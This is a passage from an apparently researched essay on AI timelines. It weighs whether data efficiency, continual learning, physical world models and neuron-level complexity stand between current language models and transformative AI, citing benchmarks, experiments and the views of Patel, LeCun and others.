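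They also ran experiments on how best to train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. With stronger weight decay and larger networks, they matched the standard recipe's error using 2.29 times less text. They then trained several networks separately and averaged the predictions, a method called ensembling. They extrapolated that infinitely many infinitely large networks would raise the reduction to a factor of 5.17. The best ensemble they actually built had five networks and reached a factor of 3.75. They also trained one small network to imitate an ensemble of eight, which kept 83% of the improvement and took an eighth of the computation to run.

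A few months later, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold improvement in data efficiency after a few weeks of work. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write explanations connecting the parts of each document, then trained a model on the explanations along with the original documents.

| Work | Real text used | Saving in data |
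|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (2025), weight decay and size | 200 million tokens | 2.29 times |
| The same, with ensembles | 200 million tokens | 5.17 times |
| The same, extra training in mathematics | 4 billion tokens | 17.5 times |
| Q Labs, ensembles | 100 million tokens | 10 times |
| Kim and colleagues (2026), added explanations | 200 million tokens | 1.8 times |

The mathematics result is the most relevant to Patel's worry about adding skills. An ensemble that started from a model Meta had already trained averaged 40.6% on three tests after further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. A single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the usual settings averaged 39.2%. Part of the improvement came from better settings. 4 billion tokens is also still perhaps a thousand times what a student reads for a mathematics degree.

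The improvement from the added explanations is harder to count as a gain in data efficiency. The model that wrote them, Llama 3.1 8B, had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so some of its knowledge may have passed to the smaller model. The researchers give reasons to think this transfer does not fully account for the improvement.

Nobody knows whether these savings hold at the scale of the leading models. The 2025 experiments covered 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggested that the advantage would persist with more. For simpler methods, Qin and colleagues found that a repeated or paraphrased token is worth less, compared with a fresh one, as models grow and have more text per weight. By their formula, unlimited rereading can help a network with 600 million weights and 20 tokens per weight as much as adding new text about four times the size of the original. For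 a network with a trillion weights, the gain is equivalent to adding only about a fifth of the original amount. The second figure extrapolates far beyond their largest model, but it is a reason not to assume that small-scale gains will carry over.

The savings also require a great deal of computation, which limits how soon developers could achieve them at larger scales. Q Labs used 18 billion weights for 100 million tokens, or 180 weights per token. At the same ratio, 10 trillion tokens would require 1.8 × 10^15 weights. A single training pass over the text would take about 10^29 operations, around 200 times what xAI used for Grok 4. If the computation that companies can afford grew fourfold each year, it would take almost four years to reach that level.

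On the generous assumption that all the gains multiply, unlimited size (8.5), weight decay and ensembles (5.17), and added explanations (1.8) would together improve data efficiency by a factor of about 80. That would reduce a gap of 50,000 to a little over 600. The true gap is probably smaller, because a model learns so much that no person knows, but we can't confidently attribute a factor of several hundred to this breadth. On current evidence, the sceptic is right that known methods do not close the gap.

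How long it would take to close the rest of the gap depends on how fast data efficiency improves, which nobody has measured over more than a year or two. If a factor of 1,000 remained and developers halved the data they needed every year, they would close the gap in ten years. If they cut it fivefold every year, they would need a little over four. Automated AI research could shorten either period. Both are long compared with a forecast of 2027 but short compared with the "decades at least" in Kokotajlo's sketch.

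Progress may not be so gradual. Gwern proposes that people generalize well because the brain has far more connections than it needs for the little data it receives. An artificial counterpart would be an enormous network trained in large, unstable steps on a small and varied set of text. It would memorize little and perform poorly for most of its training, then quite suddenly start to generalize as people do. The idea is speculative, and testing it would mean training networks with trillions of weights that appear to be failing until near the end. If it is right, data efficiency would come from size after all, and these experiments would have missed the effect because their networks were small.

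## Continual learning

A system that learned from as little data as a person would still be of limited use as a colleague if it forgot by the next day everything it had learned. Today's language models lack continual learning in the sense that developers fix the weights before release, and nothing users say afterwards changes them.

### Why new training erases old skills

Developers could keep training a model after its release, but training on new material tends to destroy old skills. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. It happens because the same weights serve many skills, and each training step adjusts them to reduce the error on the current examples. If those examples don't involve an old skill, the calculation doesn't include the damage to it.

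Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). Training it to output 3 for the input (1, 0) raises w₁ from 1 to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because only w₁ affects that output. The network then outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

Weights of 3 and −1 would get both examples right, so the network is capable of fitting both. But nothing in the new example would lead training to lower w₂. Training on both examples together finds the right weights.

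Putting old examples back in is called replay, one of three families of remedies that IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes. Another is regularization, which limits how far important weights can move. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation (2017), for instance, has the network minimize

error on the new task + (λ/2) × sum of Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. In the two-weight example this only splits the difference. If the penalty stops w₁ halfway, at 2, the network is off by one on both inputs.

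The remaining methods add new capacity for new skills. A popular one, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for changing a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

Replay is the most dependable remedy for forgetting, but developers have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Making models larger does not seem to solve the problem either, and some evidence mentioned in the newsletter suggests that larger language models forget more.

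### How the brain is thought to avoid this

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain has two memory systems that learn in different ways. The hippocampus stores a new experience at once, using patterns of active cells that overlap very little, so new memories interfere little with old ones. The neocortex learns slowly, using overlapping patterns that capture what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent experiences, and the neocortex gradually learns them, mixed in with older ones.

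They illustrated the idea with an artificial network that knew some facts about animals. When they taught it about penguins all at once, it lost much of what it knew about other animals. When they mixed penguins in with the other animals, it learned more slowly but without this loss.

The theory fits several observations. Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus in surgery, kept many memories from long before the operation, as one would expect if his neocortex had already absorbed them. In rats, cells that fire together while the animal explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether detailed memories ever become fully independent of the hippocampus.

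AI companies already have rough counterparts to the brain's fast and slow learning systems. A computer can record an event in a file immediately, and training slowly changes a network's weights. But a model in use does not regularly transfer what is in the files to its weights.

### Four ways to keep a lesson

An AI system could hold on to what it learns in at least four ways.

| Method | What changes | How long the lesson lasts | Main difficulty |
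|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text the model reads during a session | Until the session ends | Cost grows with length, and performance can drop |
| Stored notes | Files or a database outside the model | Until someone deletes them | The model has to record the right things and find them again |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, every few weeks or months | Permanently, if later training preserves it | Expense, delay and forgetting |
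| Weights that change during use | The weights, as the system works | Permanently, if later training preserves it | Forgetting, and the model's behaviour can change unpredictably |

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test for AI agents, puts all of them in one formula:

(new weights, new stored state) = U(old weights, old stored state, experience)

U is whatever procedure turns experience into learning. With notes, U changes only the stored state. With retraining it changes the weights.

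Retraining a model often enough does the same job as changing its weights during use, so there is no sharp distinction between the two. Kokotajlo's AI 2027 scenario, for example, describes a company that trains its model on recent work every week, and eventually every day.

### Patel's case for a delay

Patel made the best-known argument from this property in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had tried using language models to help produce his podcast. The tasks were short and text-only, which should have suited the models, but he rated their work 5 out of 10. A new employee might also start at 5, but would improve. He found no way to give a model general feedback that it would still use the next month.

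Patel's analogy was a music school where each student gets one attempt at the saxophone. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. He doubted that any notes would ever be good enough for a student to succeed this way.

He did see models learn within a session. If he rewrote the first few paragraphs of a draft, the model's later suggestions improved, but nothing it had learned about his preferences carried over to the next session. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that an AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that one would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

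Even this strong form of the argument does not predict stagnation. Patel expected that once AI could learn on the job, copies working throughout the economy would pool their experience, which might produce an intelligence explosion without further improvement in algorithms. In *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term* (December 2025), he expected "actual AGI" within a decade or two. He also argued that even one job involves a hundred small judgments a day that vary by person and by day, so developers cannot automate it by training a fixed set of skills into a model.

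By June 2026 the models had improved a great deal, and Dwarkesh Patel's argument had changed. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, begins with the best case against him, which is that employees often take six months to become useful, but perhaps six months of experience could fit into a model's context.

Patel has two main replies. First, he thinks that models improve fastest at "grindable" tasks, meaning those where thousands of copies can attempt the same problem in identical simulations. Programming is grindable, but winning a court case or building a company is not, because each attempt takes months, involves other people and cannot restart from the same point. An AI gets the information it needs for such work only while doing it. Patel says that labs use 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and the models currently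 learn nothing from it.

He also replies that the lessons have to be stored in the model's weights. He argues that a context that grows with every user and every month would become unmanageable, and that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalize.

The memory needed to keep months of work in context depends on the model's design. He elsewhere uses a figure of 2,000 words an hour for what a person takes in. At that rate, six months of eight-hour days come to about 2 million words, or 2.7 million tokens. Several models already accept between 1 and 2 million tokens. But a model keeps intermediate results for every token in its context, and in Llama-3 70B these take up about a third of a megabyte per token. Six months would fill almost 900 gigabytes, more than six times the space its weights need. Newer designs store several times less data per token. An agent's context also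 holds the files it opens and its own reasoning, and these can easily add up to more than a person reads and hears.

Patel adds that people do not keep a separate, ever-growing store alongside what they have learned. This is weak evidence about machines, because it only describes how people learn, and even in people the hippocampus is a partial exception. His point about generalization is stronger, because a verbatim record might not support generalization however long it grew.

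### The case that notes are enough

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Patel's analogy, in which each new saxophone student has only notes on earlier students' mistakes, understates how much notes can do. A model can read hundreds of thousands of words of notes and search through far more. It can also write new tools for itself and divide a job among copies with different instructions. Its user can rerun it from exactly the same state as many times as necessary. Mowshowitz was confident that, with enough work, he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly.

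Patel's own story about the draft supports this reply. If four corrected paragraphs were enough to show the model what he wanted, he could save them and supply them at the start of the next session. Patel also complained that a coding agent would undo a carefully chosen optimization after the reason for it dropped out of the agent's context. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason in a comment beside the code, as human programmers do.

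Notes are less convincing for skills that people cannot put into words. An experienced editor may know that a paragraph is dull without being able to state the rule. A file of examples conveys such a skill only if the model can infer the skill each time it reads the file.

Mowshowitz also rejected the first condition, thinking that models stuck at the 2025 level, with no continual learning, would still transform the world as people reorganized work around what they could do. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without any special mechanism, according to Transformer.

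Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took a position between them. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful and that AI would not automate most white-collar work without further progress. But he thought other weaknesses limited the models more on most useful tasks. In programming, for example, they were still bad at acting on their own and often got confused. He also doubted that people learn in a fundamentally different way from models. In his view, people notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but Greenblatt thought that these were differences of degree and that both were shrinking.

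If he is right, much of what looks like an inability to learn continually is a lack of data efficiency. A company could retrain a model every night on the day's corrections and still see little improvement, because a single correction is too little data for the model to learn from.

### Two predictions for 2026

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, later predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, took the opposite view and agreed with Patel. Transformer reports all three views.

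With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction has not come true if he meant models whose weights change during use. No leading company appears to have released such a model, and *Continual Learning Exam* tested eleven leading models in the autumn, all with fixed weights. If notes and long contexts can count as a satisfying solution, whether the prediction has come true depends on how well they work. Amodei's remark set no date and is too vague to be judged wrong yet.

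The absence of such a product doesn't prove that nobody can build one. As the newsletter points out, a model that learned from every conversation would also learn from people who wanted to make it racist. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told IBM's own publication that businesses trust fixed weights because what worked yesterday should work today. A company that had solved the technical problem might still prefer to retrain every few months and test each version before release.

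### What the tests show

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on the long-term memory test in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). The test requires a system to remember stories and films, keep to a user's preferences over time without reminders, carry out a procedure it learned earlier, and reproduce text or designs exactly after a delay. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 at almost everything else, and the total score across all ten abilities rose from 27% to 57%.

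That pattern is better evidence for a missing property than a list of differences from the brain. But the test is designed to measure the underlying human abilities rather than performance on tasks that a system could do by compensating for a weakness. A score of zero is therefore only weak evidence about how far notes could make up for the missing memory.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures something closer to on-the-job learning. Each of its six tasks is a series of related problems with a hidden pattern that the system can discover only by working through them. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database in which the tables have cryptic names and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. An agent that works out these conventions early needs fewer queries later. The database's structure changes halfway through,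 so the agent must also unlearn part of what it learned. The other tasks include forecasting sales, playing poker and working in an unfamiliar codebase.

To separate learning from ability, they ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The measure is

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%. Some of the results were:

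| How the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
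| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than purpose-built memory systems. It did beat the notepads and the playbook, but the top four results are within one another's margins of error. The systems learned most in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, and hardly at all in a task about confusing medical studies. They often drew a wrong conclusion early and kept it despite feedback. With GPT-5.4 and the whole history, almost all the gain came from repeated exposure to one version of a task, and little of it remained when the task changed.

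A gain of 25% is real learning with fixed weights, but most of the possible improvement was not achieved. Each series also has at most 90 problems, while a job might involve thousands. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes the weights, so the results do not show that such a method would do better.

Later comparisons also suggest that adding a memory system is not enough. In *SCLATE*, an Apple study, Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of agent software and memory on ten models. An added memory did not reliably outperform the one already built into the software, and models varied widely in how they used the same memory.

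The other is the *Continual Learning Exam* itself, which more than 50 professionals wrote. It has 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in the same job. In one, an engineer maintains an old processor design by listing which later fixes affect it, diagnosing a fault, adapting a fix, checking security and writing a notice for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise once after feedback, and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

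Those numbers don't necessarily show a failure to build on experience. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would pass all five 24% of the time. The agent must also meet every requirement of an assignment, and there are 27 on average. If it had a 99% chance of meeting each one and its errors were independent, it would still fail about a quarter of the time. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would take a separate comparison, in which the agent's memory is wiped before each task.

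One of their results shows how much performance can change while the weights stay fixed. They ran the same six models in two agent programs. With one revision allowed, the models passed an average of 28.2% of the assignments in one program and 16.8% in the other. Memory may account for only part of that difference, but improving the software around a model can greatly improve its performance.

Researchers are building more tests of this kind. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, which arranges coding, research and reasoning tasks in controlled sequences to test whether agents use their memories and can combine what they learned from separate tasks.

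### Methods that change the weights

Besides forgetting, networks that keep training can lose the ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network on thousands of image tasks in succession, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. In one experiment, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a single-layer network's.

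Their remedy, published in *Nature* in 2024, is continual backpropagation. The algorithm trains the network in the usual way but also keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the output. At regular intervals, it replaces the least useful units, a very small share of the total, with new ones. A new unit has random incoming weights, so it may respond to something the network had been missing. Its outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb the network's present behaviour. It is then exempt from replacement for a while so that it has time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of tasks.

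Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, has since started a company with Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm. The published experiments show only how to keep a network able to learn, not how to make it retain what it has already learned, and they used networks that were tiny compared with a language model.

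Sutton and Javed also argue that continual learning is necessary because the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations will always need updating. This is a good reason to expect a system that never updates to fall behind. It doesn't establish that the updates must happen in the weights during use, since a system can also be updated through notes or retraining.

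Google has borrowed more directly from the brain's division of labour. Its 2024 Titans design attaches a small memory network to a large fixed one. The small network's weights change during use whenever it receives unexpected input. Nested Learning, from 2025, extends this to many parts that change at different speeds. Its prototype outperformed a standard transformer on several language tests, but Goodhart said the results do not resolve the problem of forgetting.

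In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its marked answers to mathematics problems. The model could write code to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times to test the changes. The researchers blocked all ordinary training, so every change had to come from the model's own reasoning.

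The model's main weakness was that it often failed to stop writing. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. In its best session it adjusted one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, after which it finished more of its answers. On 490 new problems, with eight attempts at each, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. A session took a few hours on a single graphics processor.

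They also damaged a copy of the model by filling eight rows of one matrix with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model was told only that some values were corrupt. It found the matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Smaller models of the same family could not do any of this. The one with 2 billion weights made no changes, and those with 4 and 9 billion made changes that left them broken.

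This has serious limits as a method of continual learning. The model abandoned its changes in five of the eight sessions. More importantly, every session started from the original weights, and each accepted change replaced the previous one. Accuracy rose over the eight sessions because later changes happened to be better, not because the model built on earlier ones. The main improvement fixed a fault but taught the model no new mathematics. Fan and colleagues have shown that a model can make a useful change to its own weights, but not that it can keep adding what it learns to them over a year.

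### Long jobs and short research tasks

Whether transformative AI needs continual learning depends on the work that would make it transformative. It is hard to see how a system could run a company, manage a department or represent a client through a lawsuit without some way to retain what it learns for months. It is therefore plausible that AI would need continual learning to replace most workers, as long as the term covers any method of retaining lessons. The claim that a system must store those lessons in its weights is much less certain. Systems can already learn to some extent from long contexts, and nobody has compared this, on the same jobs, with a good method for updating the weights.

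Research on AI is different because many of its tasks fit within one session. An agent can read the code, run an experiment and report the result in a few hours, and the next agent can start from the report. Research groups already keep much of their knowledge in code, logs and papers. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, even though their weights were fixed. An AI company can also put the lessons of its own research into its next model. New models now sometimes arrive only two months apart, so the company's agents would have to rely on notes for about that long.

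Some parts of research do take longer to learn. A good researcher develops a sense of which ideas are worth trying from years of failed experiments, most of which nobody wrote up. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* describes a test for this kind of learning in AI agents. The test gives an agent a series of machine-learning research problems and measures how its earlier work affects where it starts, what it explores and how good its final solution is. If earlier projects don't help agents with later ones, Patel's argument would apply to research as well.

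On the second condition, Patel, the best-known sceptic, and his critics are only a few years apart. Patel gave even odds of human-level learning on the job by 2032. Kokotajlo, replying to him in 2025, gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expected automated programming to speed up the search for a way to achieve it. Someone who accepts Patel's estimate and is certain that transformative AI needs this ability should put the chance of transformative AI by 2032 no higher than 50%. If they think there is only a 40% chance that the ability is needed, the limit rises to 80%.

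Patel's date is also for AI that learns as well as a person does, and a weaker but still useful substitute might arrive earlier. An AI bookkeeper that retained half as much from each month's work as a human bookkeeper could still be worth employing if it cost a hundredth as much and a company could copy it after its first year.

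## Physical experience, neuron-level detail and processes said to be non-computable

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks today's models have a bigger problem than data efficiency or continual learning: they learn mostly from text, whereas children learn by watching and handling things. Other sceptics look for the missing property inside the nerve cell, or in mental processes that they believe no computer can reproduce.

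### LeCun's case against learning from text

After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun left to build an alternative to language models. His company, AMI, reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, LeCun observes that people and animals learn an enormous amount of background knowledge just by watching, with very little trial and error. Long before anyone could explain it to them, babies learn that unsupported objects fall. LeCun thinks common sense rests on this kind of knowledge. Text is a poor source of it because writers rarely state what every reader has already seen.

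LeCun often compares the amount of data that children and language models receive, using figures that appear in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A language model that trains on 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each takes in 60 trillion bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the child has received about 115 trillion bytes, nearly twice as much as the model. But blind children grow up just as intelligent, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters. LeCun's argument about the kind of data is stronger, because a child who tips a cup learns what happens, and reading about cups doesn't give the same practice.

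In September 2026 LeCun said in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). That could be true without delaying transformative AI, which does not have to be human-like. In an interview covered by Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he made the stronger claim that a language model has a gigantic memory but does not invent new solutions. That claim has turned out to be wrong, though it would matter a great deal for science if it were true. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to generate ideas, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, known since 1969, needed 49.

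Language models can also predict physical events in words when given a description of a situation and asked what happens next. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that these predictions take little compute and are easy for people to inspect. But they are unreliable when a task depends on physical understanding, and errors build up over long sequences. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, a sequence of 100 steps would be free of errors only 37% of the time.

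The theorem by Richens and colleagues, which shows that an agent competent at long tasks must have a world model, is compatible with LeCun's complaint because it limits the agent's error only loosely for rare events. Suppose an agent achieves goals of 51 steps with at least 90% of the best possible success rate, and an event has a true probability of one in a thousand. The theorem allows the agent's estimate of that probability to be anywhere from zero to about one in 130. An office assistant can often get by with such an error, but a robot that pours coffee a thousand times a month would spill some.

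### Predicting only what matters

LeCun thinks AI should learn from video without having to predict every detail. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a model trained to do so wastes most of its resources. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers that describes it, and another does the same for a hidden part. A third network then predicts the second list from the first. Because training compares lists rather than pixels, the lists can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of the leaves, and keep predictable ones, such as the position of the trunk. The system needs a safeguard, because it could otherwise make perfect predictions by giving every video the same list.

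In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun explained how an agent could use such a model to plan. The agent would predict the results of several sequences of actions and choose the sequence whose predicted result best meets its objectives.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper from Meta, tested this approach on robot arms. The researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on just 62 hours of recordings from robots. They gave it a photograph of the desired result. The model predicted the outcomes of many possible movements, made the one whose predicted outcome best matched the photograph, and then planned again. It had not been used before in either of the two test laboratories.

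| Task | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Move the arm to a given position | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 25% |
| Move a cup or box that the arm already holds | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 65% |

For the last two tasks, the researchers also supplied photographs of intermediate stages. These scores are too low for warehouse work. But 62 hours is less than two weeks of full-time work, which suggests that a model trained on enough video needs little physical practice. If that holds for harder tasks, LeCun's own research weakens the case for a long delay.

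### Joining observation and action

A system that only observes cannot choose what to learn next and has difficulty telling causes from coincidences. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a three-part design to address these problems.

System A learns by observation, as babies do when they learn faces. At six months they can tell monkeys' faces apart as well as people's, but by nine months they have specialized in the human faces they see every day.

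System B learns by acting. Babies, for example, learn to walk by rolling, crawling and falling over, not by copying adults. This kind of learning can discover new solutions, but it takes a huge number of attempts, especially for a body that can move in 200 to 300 independent ways.

System B can use System A's predictions to plan instead of trying movements blindly, and its actions collect informative experience for System A. DeepMind's MuZero already combines the two well enough to play Go and video games at a superhuman level.

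System M, the controller, monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error to determine when the agent should explore, plan, act or replay old memories. Engineers currently make these choices for language models, training them first on text and then by reward before freezing the weights. Dupoux and colleagues want a machine to manage its own learning, using rules that stay fixed throughout its lifetime, as they think evolution fixed the rules for human learning.

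They suggest finding those rules through a search inspired by evolution. An outer process would vary the controller and the starting state of the other two systems, and an inner process would let each version learn for a lifetime. If one lifetime takes 10^24 operations, as Carlsmith's central estimate implies, testing 10,000 versions would take 10^28, or 20 times what xAI used to train Grok 4. If the computation available to developers grew fourfold each year, it would grow 20-fold in a little over two years.

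They call their design only a blueprint, and they do not demonstrate that its parts will work together. Their argument makes a delay plausible but does not establish how long it would be. It also does not establish the first condition, because the engineers who manage training today substitute for System M, and AI agents are taking over more of their work.

In 2024 LeCun himself put human-level AI several years to a decade away. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes a rival to his approach that would scale up today's generative models and train them on several kinds of data together, such as language, images and movement. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build massive models that simulate the world, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Someone who thinks transformative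 AI is far off has to expect all these efforts to be slow.

### Robots in late 2026

Robots that can do many kinds of physical work still lag well behind AI that works on a screen. In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues wrote that robots usually learn from people through teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot to record examples. Each new skill therefore takes many hours of human work, and the controls limit how quick and agile the robot can learn to be. Training on videos of people reduces the need for teleoperation but does not eliminate it.

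Home robots depend on people in the same way. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Earlier that year another company, Physical Intelligence, demonstrated a wheeled robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it often made mistakes. In July 2026, *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* still described acting on "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile" as a task for future robots.

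Machines built for one physical job have done better. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. That month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. A driverless car's job is also easier than a household robot's in one respect, because the car has to avoid objects rather than handle them.

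### Whether AI needs a body

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the view of some philosophers that a system without senses cannot think. He imagines an AI system with no senses that begins by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This does not seem contradictory, so he looks for a hidden reason it might be impossible.

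One theory holds that all concepts come from sensory experience. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but not for "two". He also accepts that theories tying thought to the body or to action may be true of some thoughts, but not of all. He concludes that a being without senses would be limited in what it could think about, though he does not argue that language models do think. If he is right, physical experience is not necessary in principle for thought. Many current models also process images and sound, so the claim that models have no senses applies to fewer of them each year.

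Changing the world also takes physical work, however. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of American jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. One of Karnofsky's definitions of transformative AI requires it to do the tasks behind more than half of the world's wages. AI that could do only the jobs that can be done from home would fall just short of that threshold in the United States, and further short worldwide, because poorer countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

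Physical work could also limit how much AI raises output in the rest of the economy. Suppose that half the labour in making every product is physical. If AI made the other half instant and free, the same number of workers could at most double their output. The industrial revolution eventually raised output per person more than tenfold. To match that, AI without physical skill would have to make physical work more productive, by inventing better machines or telling people how to do their jobs better.

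An AI system without physical skill might well be able to do science, since it could design experiments for human technicians to carry out. One of the most valuable things it could invent is a better robot. AI research itself needs almost no physical work beyond building and running data centres. Physical skill is therefore probably necessary for replacing most workers, but not for an AI scientist that helps people build the robots. The need for robots could still add years, because factories would have to make hundreds of millions of them.

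World models might matter for office work too. According to Transformer, advocates of world models suspect that language models are unreliable on long projects because the models lack a good grasp of cause and effect. Someone launching a product in a new market, for example, breaks the goal down into steps and predicts what each will achieve. This version of LeCun's argument matters more for timelines because it concerns work that AI companies hope to automate soon. It is also easier to test. If language models keep getting better at long projects without a new design, they did not lack much that such projects require.

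### How complicated a nerve cell is

A unit in an artificial network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. A real nerve cell receives thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites, where the inputs affect one another before reaching the cell body. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much this difference matters by training artificial networks to imitate a single cell.

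The researchers used a detailed computer simulation of a large nerve cell from a rat's cortex, not a living cell. They fed it random patterns of input, recorded when it fired, and trained artificial networks to predict from the same inputs whether it would fire in each millisecond. As a check, they first tried this with a much simpler model of a neuron that only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit could imitate that model almost perfectly.

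Matching the realistic cell required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. A channel is roughly one unit that the network applies at every moment in time. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, about 99% of the time the network assigned a higher probability of firing to the first. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

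Most of the complexity came from one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor. The current it lets through depends on the local voltage, and therefore on whether neighbouring synapses are active at the same time. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

The number of layers also depends on how exact the imitation has to be. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the networks of Beniaguev and colleagues came close to their best performance with four layers. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel needed only two, according to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, because they were predicting a cell's average firing rate rather than the time of each signal.

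These findings can greatly increase estimates of the brain's size in artificial units. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the Jerusalem brain centre where the researchers work, equates one cortical cell with 600 to 900 ordinary artificial units. The human cortex has about 16 billion nerve cells, so at 900 units each it would equal about 14 trillion units. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, concluded that people who ignore this difference probably underestimate the computing power of brains.

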